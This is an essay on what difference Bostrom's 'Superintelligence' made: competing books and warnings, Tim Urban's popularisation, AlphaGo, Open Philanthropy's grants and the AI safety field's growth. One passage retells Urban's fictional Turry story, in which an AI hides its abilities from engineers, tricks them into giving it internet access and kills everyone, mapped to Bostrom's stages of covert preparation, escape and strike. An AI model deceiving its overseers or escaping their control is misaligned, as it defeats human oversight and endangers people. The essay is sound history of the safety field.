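Before the book came out, MIRI had convinced some individuals but almost no profession as a whole. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) recalls that by 2010 many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but that most of them were outside mainstream AI research. Those who were already convinced would have stayed convinced without Bostrom. MIRI had been trying to win over the mainstream for more than a decade, so it is much less clear that it could have done so by itself.

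### A similar book, nine months earlier

*Our Final Invention*, by the American documentary maker James Barrat, is the best test of whether any competent warning would have worked. It was published on 1 October 2013, nine months before Bostrom's book, and was almost as long, at 336 pages. Barrat interviewed Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and other people in the field. He explained how an intelligence explosion might happen and why the machine's makers might be unable to predict or control it. He also asked people at a conference on AGI when they expected to see it, and 42% said by 2030, though the sample wasn't neutral because many of them were trying to build AGI.

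Barrat's book did fairly well. Seth Baum praised it on a Scientific American blog, a Washington Post columnist wrote about it, and the Huffington Post put it on a list of the year's definitive technology books. But nobody credits it with starting a field. Barrat published at almost the same time as Bostrom and made many of the same points, so the difference in their reputations suggests that a good book at the right moment was not enough to earn that credit.

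Another possible explanation is that Bostrom had better luck with his readers. In August 2014 Elon Musk told his Twitter followers that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Thousands of people shared or liked the post. Musk also recommended Barrat's book, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* (2014). If *Superintelligence* had not existed, he might have sent those people to *Our Final Invention*, which was already in the shops. Some readers saw the two as the same kind of book. A reviewer for the US military's Air University Press covered them together, along with one by Kurzweil, and called all three popular science.

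The reception of Barrat's book also shows how respectable the subject was before Bostrom's was published. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, wrote about Barrat for the New Yorker's website in October 2013. He doubted Barrat's claim that any sufficiently complex system with goals would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, since existing AI systems showed no such drives. But he thought Barrat was right to raise the question, because a machine's goals might change as it became more intelligent.

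In the December 2014 EconTalk podcast interview *Gary Marcus on the Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, Marcus recalled that his New Yorker editor had advised him a couple of years earlier not to write about this. The editor thought that it would sound like science fiction and that it "will not be good for your reputation", as Marcus put it in an extract on the blog Afflictor. Marcus did publish something, but less than he wanted.

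This is good evidence that the stigma was real and stopped a scientist from saying everything he wanted to say. But it had begun to weaken before July 2014, because a famous magazine had already published Marcus on the subject. By the time of the interview, he said, everybody was talking about it. He didn't know whether the reason was Bostrom's book or a run of exaggerated news stories that made AI seem closer than it was. He was unusually well placed to notice, so his uncertainty is a reason to be wary of giving the book all the credit.

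Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us*, a short introduction for general readers published by MIRI, also came out in early 2014. It would have existed without *Superintelligence*, but it might not have without Bostrom, because Armstrong worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. It also lacked a large publisher or a well-known author to bring it to people who had never heard of either institute.

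### Four scientists and a film

Russell was the most important potential substitute for Bostrom, because AI researchers could hardly dismiss him as someone who didn't understand AI. By 2013 he was convinced that the question of superhuman AI belonged in the mainstream of his field and was possibly the most important one facing humanity. That November he tried out his ideas on an audience of mostly retired people at the Dulwich Picture Gallery, an art museum in London. He listed five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including everyone dying and a cure for ageing, and chose the invention of superintelligent AI. He also asked the audience to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had sent a message saying it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He thought people would panic at such a message, yet they hardly reacted to the prospect of superintelligent machines.

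A Hollywood film gave Russell a much larger audience. In April 2014 National Public Radio asked him to talk about *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a Berkeley AI professor whose uploaded mind threatens to take over the world. Russell, who is also an AI professor at Berkeley, went to see it. On 19 April he and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, published a response to the film in the Huffington Post. He writes that from then on he was publicly committed to the view that his own field might endanger humanity.

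The article reached British readers on 1 May, when Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) set out their full argument in The Independent. In *Stephen Hawking*, they warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. Their argument resembles a very short version of Bostrom's. They argued that no physical law prevents a machine from outperforming a human brain, and that such a machine could set off an intelligence explosion and then outwit financial markets, researchers and political leaders. They wrote that AI's impact depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all.

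Two months before Bostrom's book came out, the most famous living physicist, a Nobel laureate and the co-author of the leading AI textbook had all publicly raised its main worry. This seriously weakens the claim that Bostrom was the first to make the subject respectable. Russell had reached his conclusion before the book existed, so the book can't have caused it.

The article was not independent of Bostrom's circle, though. It listed four non-profit institutes that did serious research on these issues. Bostrom ran one of them, Yudkowsky had helped to found another, and Tallinn had helped to found the other two. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre (Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy, 2014). The article would almost certainly have appeared without Bostrom's book, but it might not have if Bostrom and Yudkowsky had never written anything.

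It was also only a few hundred words long. A worried newspaper reader would have learned from it that control might be difficult, but not why. It didn't explain why testing might fail, or how a machine could do what its designers asked and still cause a disaster.

### Tim Urban's debt to Bostrom

The blogger Tim Urban probably introduced more people to superintelligence than most academics could. *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015) appeared on his site as two long essays, the first on 22 January 2015. The first had about 22,000 shares on social media by the time the second came out. Urban used jokes and cartoons and wrote for people who had never thought about the subject, and he admitted he had been one of them.

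Urban relied heavily on *Superintelligence*, so the book's effect on the public looks larger than it would if he had worked out these ideas without reading it. In the notes to his second Wait But Why essay, he cites the book at least six times and Barrat three times. He retells its fable of the sparrows and the owl, and uses its division of AI systems into oracles, genies and "sovereigns", which pursue a broad goal without waiting for orders. He also borrows the orthogonality thesis and the example of an AI that makes people smile by paralysing their faces.

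The influence is clearest in the essay's best-known part, a story about an AI called Turry whose job is to write marketing notes by hand. Turry becomes superintelligent, hides this from the engineers, tricks them into connecting it to the internet, kills everyone and covers the Earth in notes. Urban invented the story, but he matches its stages to Bostrom's account of how a machine might take over: covert preparation, escape, a strike, and open pursuit of its goal.

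Urban passed on Bostrom's warnings, but also his idea of a decisive strategic advantage, the part of the argument that critics blame for the AI race. He told his readers that if the first superintelligence was friendly, people would be in very good hands.

Urban might still have written about AI without Bostrom's book. He could have drawn on Barrat's book, which he called the best overview, as well as Kurzweil and several papers by MIRI's researchers. He also writes that he started out highly sceptical but kept hearing very intelligent people worry about AI. But his essays would have been different, probably with more of Kurzweil's optimism and a weaker explanation of how things could go wrong. Urban's published essays belong among the book's effects. So does *Superintelligence FAQ*, whose author says its explanations are loosely adapted from the book.

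### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. The win had nothing to do with Bostrom's book, and it surprised many people who understood the game. In 1997 the best Go program had won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who gave it an 11-stone head start. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional without a handicap. According to Russell, some experts had not expected a machine to beat a champion until 2097, if ever.

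AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 gave people who thought human-level AI was centuries away good reason to reconsider. It showed that a program could go from mediocre to better at Go than anyone alive within months, and people could understand that without reading philosophy. If Bostrom's book had never appeared, many of its readers might have started worrying then, about twenty months later than they did.

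But it is easy to exaggerate how much an event can do alone. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, newspapers everywhere covered it, but no field of AI safety followed. A person could watch a machine win a board game and conclude nothing about what machines could do beyond board games. Russell told Ford, in *Architects of Intelligence*, that AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero had drawn a lot of media attention to deep learning. But attention to a technology doesn't necessarily make people fear it, and some people who saw the match may have wanted to invest.

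AlphaGo alarmed some observers because they already had a theory about where such progress might lead. *Superintelligence FAQ*, for example, uses the history of computer Go to argue that AI could pass quickly from below human level to far above it, leaving little time to prepare. This is a reasonable use of the evidence, although Go is one narrow skill. But the theory came from Bostrom. Without his book, people would have had to get it from Yudkowsky, Barrat or Russell, and fewer of them might have known it when the match took place.

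### Books by scientists

Three scientists later published books that might have had the same effect as Bostrom's. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, published *The Technological Singularity* with MIT Press in 2015. On paper he looks like the closest match, since he had a university post, a university press and more experience of building AI than Bostrom. But his book came out after the subject had become fashionable. *Removing Humans from the AI Loop*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, began with Musk's remark that people were "summoning the demon". Shanahan's book shows that an academic publisher was willing to publish on the subject within about a year of Bostrom's book, but not that one would have done so if Bostrom's had sold poorly.

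Tegmark's *Life 3.0* followed in August 2017 and Russell's *Human Compatible* in October 2019. Both men had already signed the 2014 article, so neither needed Bostrom to alert him to the danger. It is harder to say whether they would have written these books at the same time without him.

| Date | Work or event | Who was behind it | Main audience | Independent of the book? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
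| From 2000 | Writings of Yudkowsky and MIRI | A self-taught theorist and a small institute | Online readers, a few donors | Yes |
| October 2013 | *Our Final Invention* | A documentary maker | General readers | Yes |
| Early 2014 | *Smarter Than Us* | A researcher at Bostrom's institute | General readers, mostly online | Yes, but not of Bostrom |
| April–May 2014 | Article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek | Three physicists and an AI professor | Newspaper readers | Yes |
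| **July 2014** | ***Superintelligence*** | **An Oxford philosopher** | **Academics, technology executives, general readers** | |
| January 2015 | *The AI Revolution* | A popular blogger | A mass online audience | No |
| 2015 | *The Technological Singularity* | A robotics professor | General readers | Unclear |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo's victory | DeepMind | Worldwide | Yes |
| August 2017 | *Life 3.0* | A physics professor | General readers | The author's concern was; the book's timing may not be |
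| October 2019 | *Human Compatible* | An AI professor | General readers and AI researchers | The author's concern was; the book's timing may not be |

### What the others lacked

Before *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, no author whom universities and newspapers would take seriously had published a full account of the argument. The book's individual features were not unique. Barrat's book was about as long, Yudkowsky had already developed most of the ideas, Hawking was far more famous than Bostrom, and Russell knew far more about AI. But someone who wanted to reject the idea could say that Barrat was a film-maker, that Yudkowsky had no degree, or that four scientists had written a short article about a film.

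The combination mattered most to people who needed to examine the argument in detail. An AI researcher could dismiss a newspaper article by saying it gave no reason to think control would be hard. Bostrom had considered the obvious solutions and tried to show how each might fail, so anyone who wanted to answer him properly had to find a mistake in his reasoning. Some critics didn't try, including Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Still, a student or donor who found that reply too quick could read the full argument in Bostrom's book.

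The combination probably mattered less to people who mainly needed to hear that somebody important was worried, since they could already hear that from Hawking. Musk had other sources, including his contacts at DeepMind, so he might well have warned the public in 2014 without reading Bostrom.

### How long the gap would have lasted

How much later things would have happened without the book therefore depends on the effect. Newspaper coverage and warnings from famous people would have come almost as soon, probably delayed by a year at most, because Hawking and his co-authors had already published their article and reporters had found that the subject attracted readers.

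A comparable book would have taken longer, probably one to five years. The one-year estimate assumes somebody was nearly ready to write one. Bostrom might have finished the survey of existential risks he had set aside. Russell had an argument, an audience and a public position by the spring of 2014. A publisher who had noticed the interest in *Transcendence* and Hawking could have asked him for a book, and he might have finished it in about a year if he wrote quickly.

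The long end of the range is the five years and three months between *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*. A sceptic could say that only Russell had enough authority to make AI researchers answer a book-length argument, and that he didn't publish one until 2019. But Bostrom's book could have affected Russell's timing in either direction. Russell may have felt less urgency because a good book on the subject was already available. Or he may have found it easier to write and sell his own because Bostrom had created a market, in which case he might have taken even longer without Bostrom.

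Without *Superintelligence*, a reasonable guess is that a serious book on the subject would have appeared two or three years later. Many more people wanted to know where AI was heading after AlphaGo, so the subject probably wouldn't have gone without such a book for long, and Tegmark published one in August 2017 anyway. The delay would have been much longer than five years only if Russell, Tegmark, Shanahan and Bostrom himself had all stayed silent or gone unread. Only people who ignored all of these writers and AlphaGo would have waited until ChatGPT in 2022 to take an interest.

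A book that took the place of *Superintelligence* might also have had a different message. Russell thinks the basic error in AI is to define an intelligent machine as one that achieves its objectives, because people may give it the wrong ones. He proposes designing machines in a new way so that they remain beneficial. If his had been the first serious book that technology executives read on the subject, they might have thought more about how to build AI differently and less about what the first project to succeed could do with its lead.

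## Money for AI safety

Open Philanthropy is the best-documented case of the book influencing a donor, because Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, published an account of how he changed his mind about AI risk. Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in 2007. Open Philanthropy grew out of it and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Open Philanthropy deliberately gave a few senior people a lot of say over which causes to fund, so Karnofsky's opinion of an argument could decide where millions of dollars went.

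### Why Karnofsky doubted the argument

Karnofsky first came across the argument in 2007, through people who admired MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a 2016 memo, he recalls finding it fascinating. He accepted that very powerful AI was possible and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge whether MIRI's work mattered, so he looked at who else took it seriously. Almost nobody with relevant expertise did, and many of the people he talked to found it silly. He guessed that the experts had a strong reply but weren't bothering to give it.

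By 2012 Karnofsky thought he knew the reply. MIRI seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent, which chooses actions to pursue a goal. He thought it might be more like a tool, which works out an answer and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, as route-planning software does. His friends in technical fields often found this intuitive, and none of the MIRI supporters he spoke to could give him a good reason to expect agents.

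His confidence weakened after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. From what they told him, their colleagues didn't seem to have a strong reply. Mostly they weren't interested in the subject, or they were afraid of looking unserious. In January 2014 his team began a preliminary inquiry and talked to a few AI researchers.

That June, a month before the book came out, his colleague Alexander Berger described the team's progress in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger, 2014). He put AI third among the candidates, after biosecurity and research on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate). He was inclined to trust the majority of AI researchers, who weren't worried about powerful autonomous machines, but he hadn't seen any of them publish a rigorous case for their confidence. Karnofsky added a note saying he was considerably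 keener on AI as a focus area. He was trying to find out whether the experts had good reasons for doing nothing or were neglecting a real problem. "My current guess is that the latter is the case", he wrote, and if that proved right, he hoped to make AI a priority.

This note is the best evidence about what Karnofsky would have done without the book. He wrote it before the book came out, so hindsight can't have influenced it, and he was already leaning towards funding the field. He may have skimmed an advance copy by then, but he found its message familiar, so it probably wasn't why he was leaning that way.

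### What the book's reception told him

Karnofsky thought the book made much the same arguments as MIRI had, but more clearly and carefully. Since MIRI had had no success with them, he expected people in AI to ignore the book or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of praise, some of it from public figures. Russell agreed that aligning AI with human values was a real problem. Karnofsky's friends in the field gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He read the critics, including some AI researchers, and found none of them compelling. None of the researchers raised his own objection about tools and agents. He calls the book's publication and reception his "most dramatic update" on whether experts had good counterarguments.

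It may seem odd that a book could change his mind without telling him much that was new. But he was learning from other people's reactions to it, and a little probability theory shows how that can work. Suppose he started out 80% confident that the experts had a strong reply they hadn't published. Suppose also that, if they had one, a famous book would provoke somebody into publishing it nine times out of ten. If nobody does, the probability that the reply exists falls to

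(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 29%.

Now suppose the book is obscure, so experts with a strong reply would publish it only one time in ten. Their silence then lowers the probability that they have one only from 80% to 78%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning explains why MIRI's essays and James Barrat's 2013 book made similar arguments without having this effect on Karnofsky, because few AI researchers had felt any need to answer them.

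The book's prominence therefore mattered more to him than its originality, although the careful writing presumably helped make it prominent. Another prominent statement of the argument might have had the same effect if it had been detailed enough for an expert to refute, which Hawking and Russell's newspaper article was not.

The test Karnofsky used was not very strict. GiveWell staff relied partly on an online discussion of the book at Edge.org, a website where scientists and other intellectuals exchange short essays. GiveWell's report on the inquiry, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, calls the arguments in that discussion broadly representative of those the staff had seen against worrying. But busy people writing brief comments may not produce their best objections. Karnofsky thought that successful machine-learning researchers hadn't necessarily had the time or inclination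 to think about long-term risks. If so, their failure to refute Bostrom showed only that they had no answer ready, not that no good answer existed. Their failure still undermined his reason for deferring to them.

The memo was also written from memory, two years after the book came out, and people tend to remember a change of mind as tidier than it was. A historian might still trust its main claim, because the writer admits to having predicted the opposite of what happened.

 

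Karnofsky had nothing obvious to gain by admitting that he had misjudged how experts would react, and the June 2014 note independently confirms that he was focused on this question.

### From interest to grants

Open Philanthropy held off on funding AI safety after the book came out. In an update that October, it reported that its programme officer Howie Lempel was looking closely at biosecurity and geoengineering and giving AI a shallower look. The staff then paused the AI inquiry because they had heard about a conference on the subject planned for January 2015. Karnofsky says the conference was another major influence on his thinking and convinced him that his earlier view had been wrong.

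He also lists causes that had little to do with either event. He learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success. Reinforcement learning made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, so his 2012 objection looked weaker on technical grounds too. He came to think better of speculative long-term projects and of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and he thought MIRI had become better run. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), his published summary of the memo, lists the book's reception alongside the conference and what he had learned from getting to know AI researchers.

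The book's success also gave Karnofsky a reason not to fund AI safety. Open Philanthropy looked for causes that other donors neglected, and he worried that all the new attention and money meant AI safety no longer needed his support. He spent much of 2015 checking whether this was true before announcing in 2016, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the cause would be a major priority that year and that he was making a larger bet on it than on any other.

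By then, several of the people involved had come from Bostrom's institute. Nick Beckstead, who shared a house with Karnofsky, had worked there before joining Open Philanthropy in late 2014. Daniel Dewey had also worked there. Open Philanthropy first hired him to survey the field and then, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, to work on AI risk full time. Karnofsky calls his changing social circle a relatively minor factor, but even without the book, he would still have been working and living with people who knew its arguments well.

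The University of Oxford cites a statement from Open Philanthropy that also conflates the book's influence with its author's. A programme officer told the university in 2020 that Bostrom's work had directly informed Open Philanthropy's decisions, and singled out his work on "astronomical waste", part of his case for putting future generations first. Karnofsky had known that argument since about 2007, before the book came out, so it counts as Bostrom's influence but not the book's.

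### The conference in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute organized the conference that impressed Karnofsky. The institute existed before the book came out, and its president was Max Tegmark, one of Hawking's co-authors.

About eighty people met in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the programme and the organisers, who included Russell, all three founders of DeepMind, and the research directors Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, but not Bostrom. Jaan Tallinn and the Cambridge centre he had helped to found supported the conference. The organisers kept journalists out and promised that nobody would repeat a speaker's remarks without permission, so that researchers could talk freely.

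Only one of the programme's four long sessions was about Bostrom's subject. It was called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Bostrom spoke in it along with Tallinn, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman. In their notes for the session, the organisers asked whether "friendly AI", which was Yudkowsky's term rather than Bostrom's, was possible. The other three sessions dealt with jobs and economic growth, how and when human-level AI might arrive, and law and ethics.

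Tegmark told The New Yorker, for its profile of Bostrom, that somebody had advised him to put Valium in people's drinks to prevent fist fights, but that people were ready to listen to each other by the time Bostrom's session began. An earlier meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California had ended in scepticism about the subject. The book had come out between the two meetings, but deep learning had also transformed the field, and Russell said that nearly all his contemporaries had seen progress they didn't expect. Comparing the meetings therefore can't show whether the book or deep learning changed the mood.

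The Future of Life Institute's *From the New Yorker* (2015) attributes the conference to growing concern among researchers. The book probably added to that concern and may have persuaded some people to come. But Russell and Tegmark had taken their public position before the book came out, and Tallinn had been worried for years. They could have held a conference without it, though perhaps some months later and with a more sceptical audience.

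Shortly afterwards, the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Russell, Tegmark and Dewey, who was then at Oxford, wrote the first drafts of the letter and the accompanying research priorities. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, more than five thousand people signed, including influential researchers from universities and companies. Bostrom's institute helped word the letter through Dewey, but the letter was much broader than the book. Karnofsky says he didn't take it as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. He did conclude from the letter and from reports of the meeting that the hidden rebuttal he had once imagined didn't exist.

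### Musk's ten million dollars

On 15 January 2015 Musk announced that he would give the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He had recommended Bostrom's book five months earlier, but the reason he gave for the donation was that he agreed with leading AI researchers. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

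Donors often say that sort of thing in press releases, and he had his own worries before he saw the letter. Still, the conference gave him something to fund and a list of respected people who wanted it funded. He also had a link to the field that didn't depend on the book, because he was already an adviser to the Cambridge centre (CSER, 2015). He might have made the gift without *Superintelligence*, but it seems unlikely that he would have made it in January 2015 without the conference.

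The institute offered about $6 million of the money in a first competition for research grants. Nearly 300 teams applied. Lempel reviewed the first-round applications on Open Philanthropy's behalf, with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers, and they found more good proposals than the money could cover. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, its first substantial grant for AI safety, a year after the book came out. The competition eventually funded 37 projects.

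Some of the money went to Bostrom's own institute, which shared a £1 million grant with the Cambridge centre, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). The New Yorker reported that the institute was also helping to evaluate proposals for the programme. This doesn't mean it judged its own application, but the field was so small that the same few organisations kept appearing as advisers, organisers and recipients.

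Open Philanthropy later examined what its own contribution had changed, which funders don't often do in public. *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (Coefficient Giving, 2017) estimates that about eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded without the extra money, though the institute might have funded even those by making the other grants smaller. Six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well after a year. Amodei's reviewing may have mattered as much as the money, since four projects he supported in the first round would probably have been rejected at that stage without him.

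The staff also judged that, across the whole competition, nine of the more promising projects probably wouldn't have happened without it. But they thought eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement who were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway, and that at least some of the six projects on policy and strategy might also have gone ahead. Because Musk had already provided money, they thought their own effect on the wider field was probably small. The book's share of that effect must be smaller still, since it was only one of the reasons Open Philanthropy took part.

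The open letter may also have influenced public funding. An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for including language like the institute's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy's staff didn't know how much difference this made.

### How much Open Philanthropy gave

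Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety was modest for its first two years in the field. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article about its early grants, puts the total at around $7.5 million by September 2016, when Karnofsky wrote publicly that he had changed his mind.

According to the University of Oxford, Open Philanthropy had committed $114,813,767 to projects on the risks of advanced AI by late 2020. That implies an average of about $27 million a year after September 2016, although a few large grants account for much of the total.

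Later figures are less reliable. Longterm Wiki, a largely machine-written reference site, puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving at $336 million in total and about $50 million in 2024. If these figures are roughly right, its annual giving nearly doubled after 2020.

Oxford presents the $114.8 million as an example of funding that followed from the global conversation the book helped to start. A reader could easily get the impression that the book caused all of it, though the university doesn't claim this.

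### The grant to OpenAI

The largest early grant makes it harder to call this money good for safety. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. This was four times what it had given the whole field by September 2016, and about a quarter of the $114.8 million, which presumably includes it.

Open Philanthropy hoped to influence how OpenAI handled safety, and it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. If he made the company more careful, the grant may have been one of Open Philanthropy's best. But if it mainly gave a young laboratory money and the approval of a leading safety funder, it may have helped speed up the race Bostrom had warned about. OpenAI already had rich backers and would probably have survived without the grant, which limits how much good or harm the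 grant could have done.

Anyone who credits the book with Open Philanthropy's $114.8 million in spending must also attribute the $30 million OpenAI grant to it. Likewise, a critic who blames the book for that grant must credit it with the rest of the spending.

### How much money the book brought forward

Karnofsky was already interested in AI safety in June 2014, so the main question is how much later Open Philanthropy would have entered the field without the book. Nobody can observe that delay, so the delays used here are assumptions.

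Let *G*(*t*) be the total that Open Philanthropy had given by date *t*. If the book brought the whole programme forward by *d* years, then without it the total at that date would have been only *G*(*t* − *d*). The early money is the difference:

early money = *G*(*t*) − *G*(*t* − *d*)

The total was about $1.2 million in September 2015, $7.5 million a year later and $114.8 million in late 2020. The simplest assumption for the period between the last two figures is that the total rose steadily by $27 million a year.

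| Assumption | Early money by September 2016 | Early money by late 2020 | Share of the 2020 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay without the book | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| One-year delay | $6.3 million | $27 million | 23% |
| Three-year delay | $7.5 million | $80 million | 70% |
| Credit the book with everything | $7.5 million | $114.8 million | 100% |

The last row would be correct only if Open Philanthropy would never have funded AI safety without the book. In the other rows, the book adds no money. With a three-year delay, Open Philanthropy would still have given the $114.8 million, but it would have reached that total in late 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, instead of late 2020.

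A short delay also matters more early on. A one-year delay accounts for less than a quarter of the money by 2020 but most of it by September 2016. At that time there were few other large donors, and a small grant could still help train the field's first researchers.

The steady rate is slightly wrong, because it puts the total at about $34 million in the autumn of 2017, when the OpenAI grant and the earlier $7.5 million already came to $37.5 million. Correcting this would take a few million dollars off the figure for a three-year delay. A more serious problem is that the programme might have unfolded differently after a late start. Karnofsky might have spent faster to catch up, in which case the table's estimate of the book's effect is too high. Or he might have permanently missed some opportunities. After a three-year delay, the grant to OpenAI would have come in 2020, when the company already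 had a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft and might not have offered a board seat for $30 million. People who think that grant did harm would count losing it as a benefit of the delay.

A delay of about a year seems the most plausible of the three. No delay seems unlikely, because Karnofsky was surprised by the book's reception and ranked it above everything else that changed his mind about the experts. A three-year delay also seems unlikely, because he would have had to hold back until about 2018. His inquiry was under way before publication, he worked with people from Bostrom's institute, and Russell and Tegmark would probably have brought AI researchers together sooner or later. AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 would have given him another reason to look again. Assuming a one-year delay, the book accounts for about $27 million of Open Philanthropy's giving by late 2020, all of which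 would have come a year later anyway.

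## Researchers and the subject's academic standing

Grants for AI safety could only help if there were people able and willing to do the work, and in 2014 there were very few. Probably between ten and twenty people worked full time on the control problem, most of them at MIRI or Bostrom's institute, though nobody kept a count. By 2025 the field had about a thousand people. The book came out near the beginning of this growth, but the timing alone doesn't show how much the book contributed to it.

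### How fast the field grew

The later figures are firmer, but they don't all measure the same thing. In 2021 about 117 people received a survey for researchers who study the long-term effects of AI, according to *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, an online discussion. Seventeen of them worked at MIRI and the rest at five other organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, so the figure leaves out safety researchers elsewhere. Stephen McAleese, who has tried to count the whole field, estimated in 2022 that it had the equivalent of 300 full-time technical researchers and another 100 working on subjects such as policy. In 2025 his estimates were about 600 and 500.

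| Year | People in the field | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 10 to 20 (a guess) | The book comes out in July |
| 2021 | 117 at six organisations | Large donors have been funding the field for six years |
| 2022 | 400 | ChatGPT comes out in November |
| 2025 | 1,100 | Chatbots have been in wide use for over two years |

If the field had 15 people in 2014, it grew by about 50% a year until 2022 and by about 40% a year over the next three years. More people joined after ChatGPT than in the eight years before it, but the rate of growth didn't rise. So something was already drawing people in quickly before ChatGPT.

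It is hard to tell from the dates whether the book caused the growth in research. Musk's donation came six months after publication, and AlphaGo's victory and Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI a priority followed within about two years. *EA Survey 2020* reports that effective altruists had also given AI risk steadily higher priority since 2015, and global poverty lower priority, although some of the change may have come from people joining and leaving the movement. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Burden (2023) credits the book and the deep learning revolution together with attracting talent and money, but says only that the book's publicity "may have contributed" to the growth in research.

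### What people said had influenced them

Asking the people who joined is a better way to separate these causes. Open Philanthropy did this between September and November 2020, in a survey of up to 217 people whom it or its advisers expected to do a lot of good in their careers. Most worked on protecting the long-term future or were interested in doing so. Not all were AI safety researchers, since some people with that aim work on other dangers, such as pandemics.

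The survey asked respondents to rate 34 organisations, authors and meeting places by how much each had helped or hindered their positive impact on the world. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, reports that Bostrom's works were among the seven influences that did well on every measure he used. The others were Yudkowsky's works, Peter Singer's works, Bostrom's institute, local and university groups, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. Books, blogs and other writing got 20–30% of the total credit, and organisations got 60–70%.

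Bostrom's works did much less well as an introduction. When Open Philanthropy looked at how respondents had first come across effective altruism or related ideas, only 4% (eight or nine people) named a school or university class, and fewer still named Bostrom's work. Some named Tim Urban's blog, which had relayed Bostrom's arguments in one of its two relevant posts. A friend or another personal contact had played a part in 79 of 217 cases.

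The two results are compatible. Someone might hear about AI risk from a friend and then read *Superintelligence* to find out whether the concern made sense. The book could then persuade them, even though they already knew about the subject.

These figures allow a very rough estimate of the book's share of the field. No influence received more than 10% of the points in Open Philanthropy's rating exercise. If the same limit held for the 400 people in the field in 2022, Bostrom's works would get credit for at most 40 of them. If under 4% first encountered the ideas through his works, that would be fewer than 16 people. Both figures cover everything Bostrom wrote, so the book's share must be smaller.

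But the estimate could also be too low. It leaves out people whom Urban's essays or Karnofsky's grants brought in, and Rose says the survey tended to miss people who had joined long before 2020, which may include many of the book's first readers. It also measures credit, in the same spirit as the Shapley value. The counterfactual impact might be quite different, since anyone who would have come across the argument elsewhere didn't need the book to hear it. Thirteen respondents described finding two sets of ideas independently, often Bostrom's work and effective altruism, and Rose thought the real number was much higher because the survey hadn't asked about this.

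Other surveys are less useful because they ask about effective altruism as a whole. In *EA Survey 2019*, Moss analysed 139 comments from people who had first heard of the movement through a book. Half mentioned Singer and 35% mentioned the philosopher William MacAskill. Bostrom was mentioned only in the comments about podcasts, by 1% of 115 people. But someone could easily have learned about charity from Singer and about AI from Bostrom some years later.

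### Researchers' own accounts

Richard Ngo, who went on to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, lists *Superintelligence* among dozens of other books in *My intellectual influences* (2020), under a heading for the sciences. The book clearly mattered to him, but the list doesn't show whether he would have chosen another career without it.

Ben Garfinkel studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale, graduated in 2016, and later joined Bostrom's institute. He says he found the classic arguments for AI risk "quite convincing" at first, but he became one of their most careful critics. The book gives the fullest version of those arguments, so it may have helped to recruit him without permanently convincing him.

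Rohin Shah was a doctoral student in programming languages before he moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016. In an online discussion with Garfinkel, he said that he and others had chosen to work with machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach and thought theirs would achieve more. He didn't mention the book. Paul Christiano, one of the most influential safety researchers, didn't need the book to draw him into the field, since he was already writing papers with Yudkowsky in 2013.

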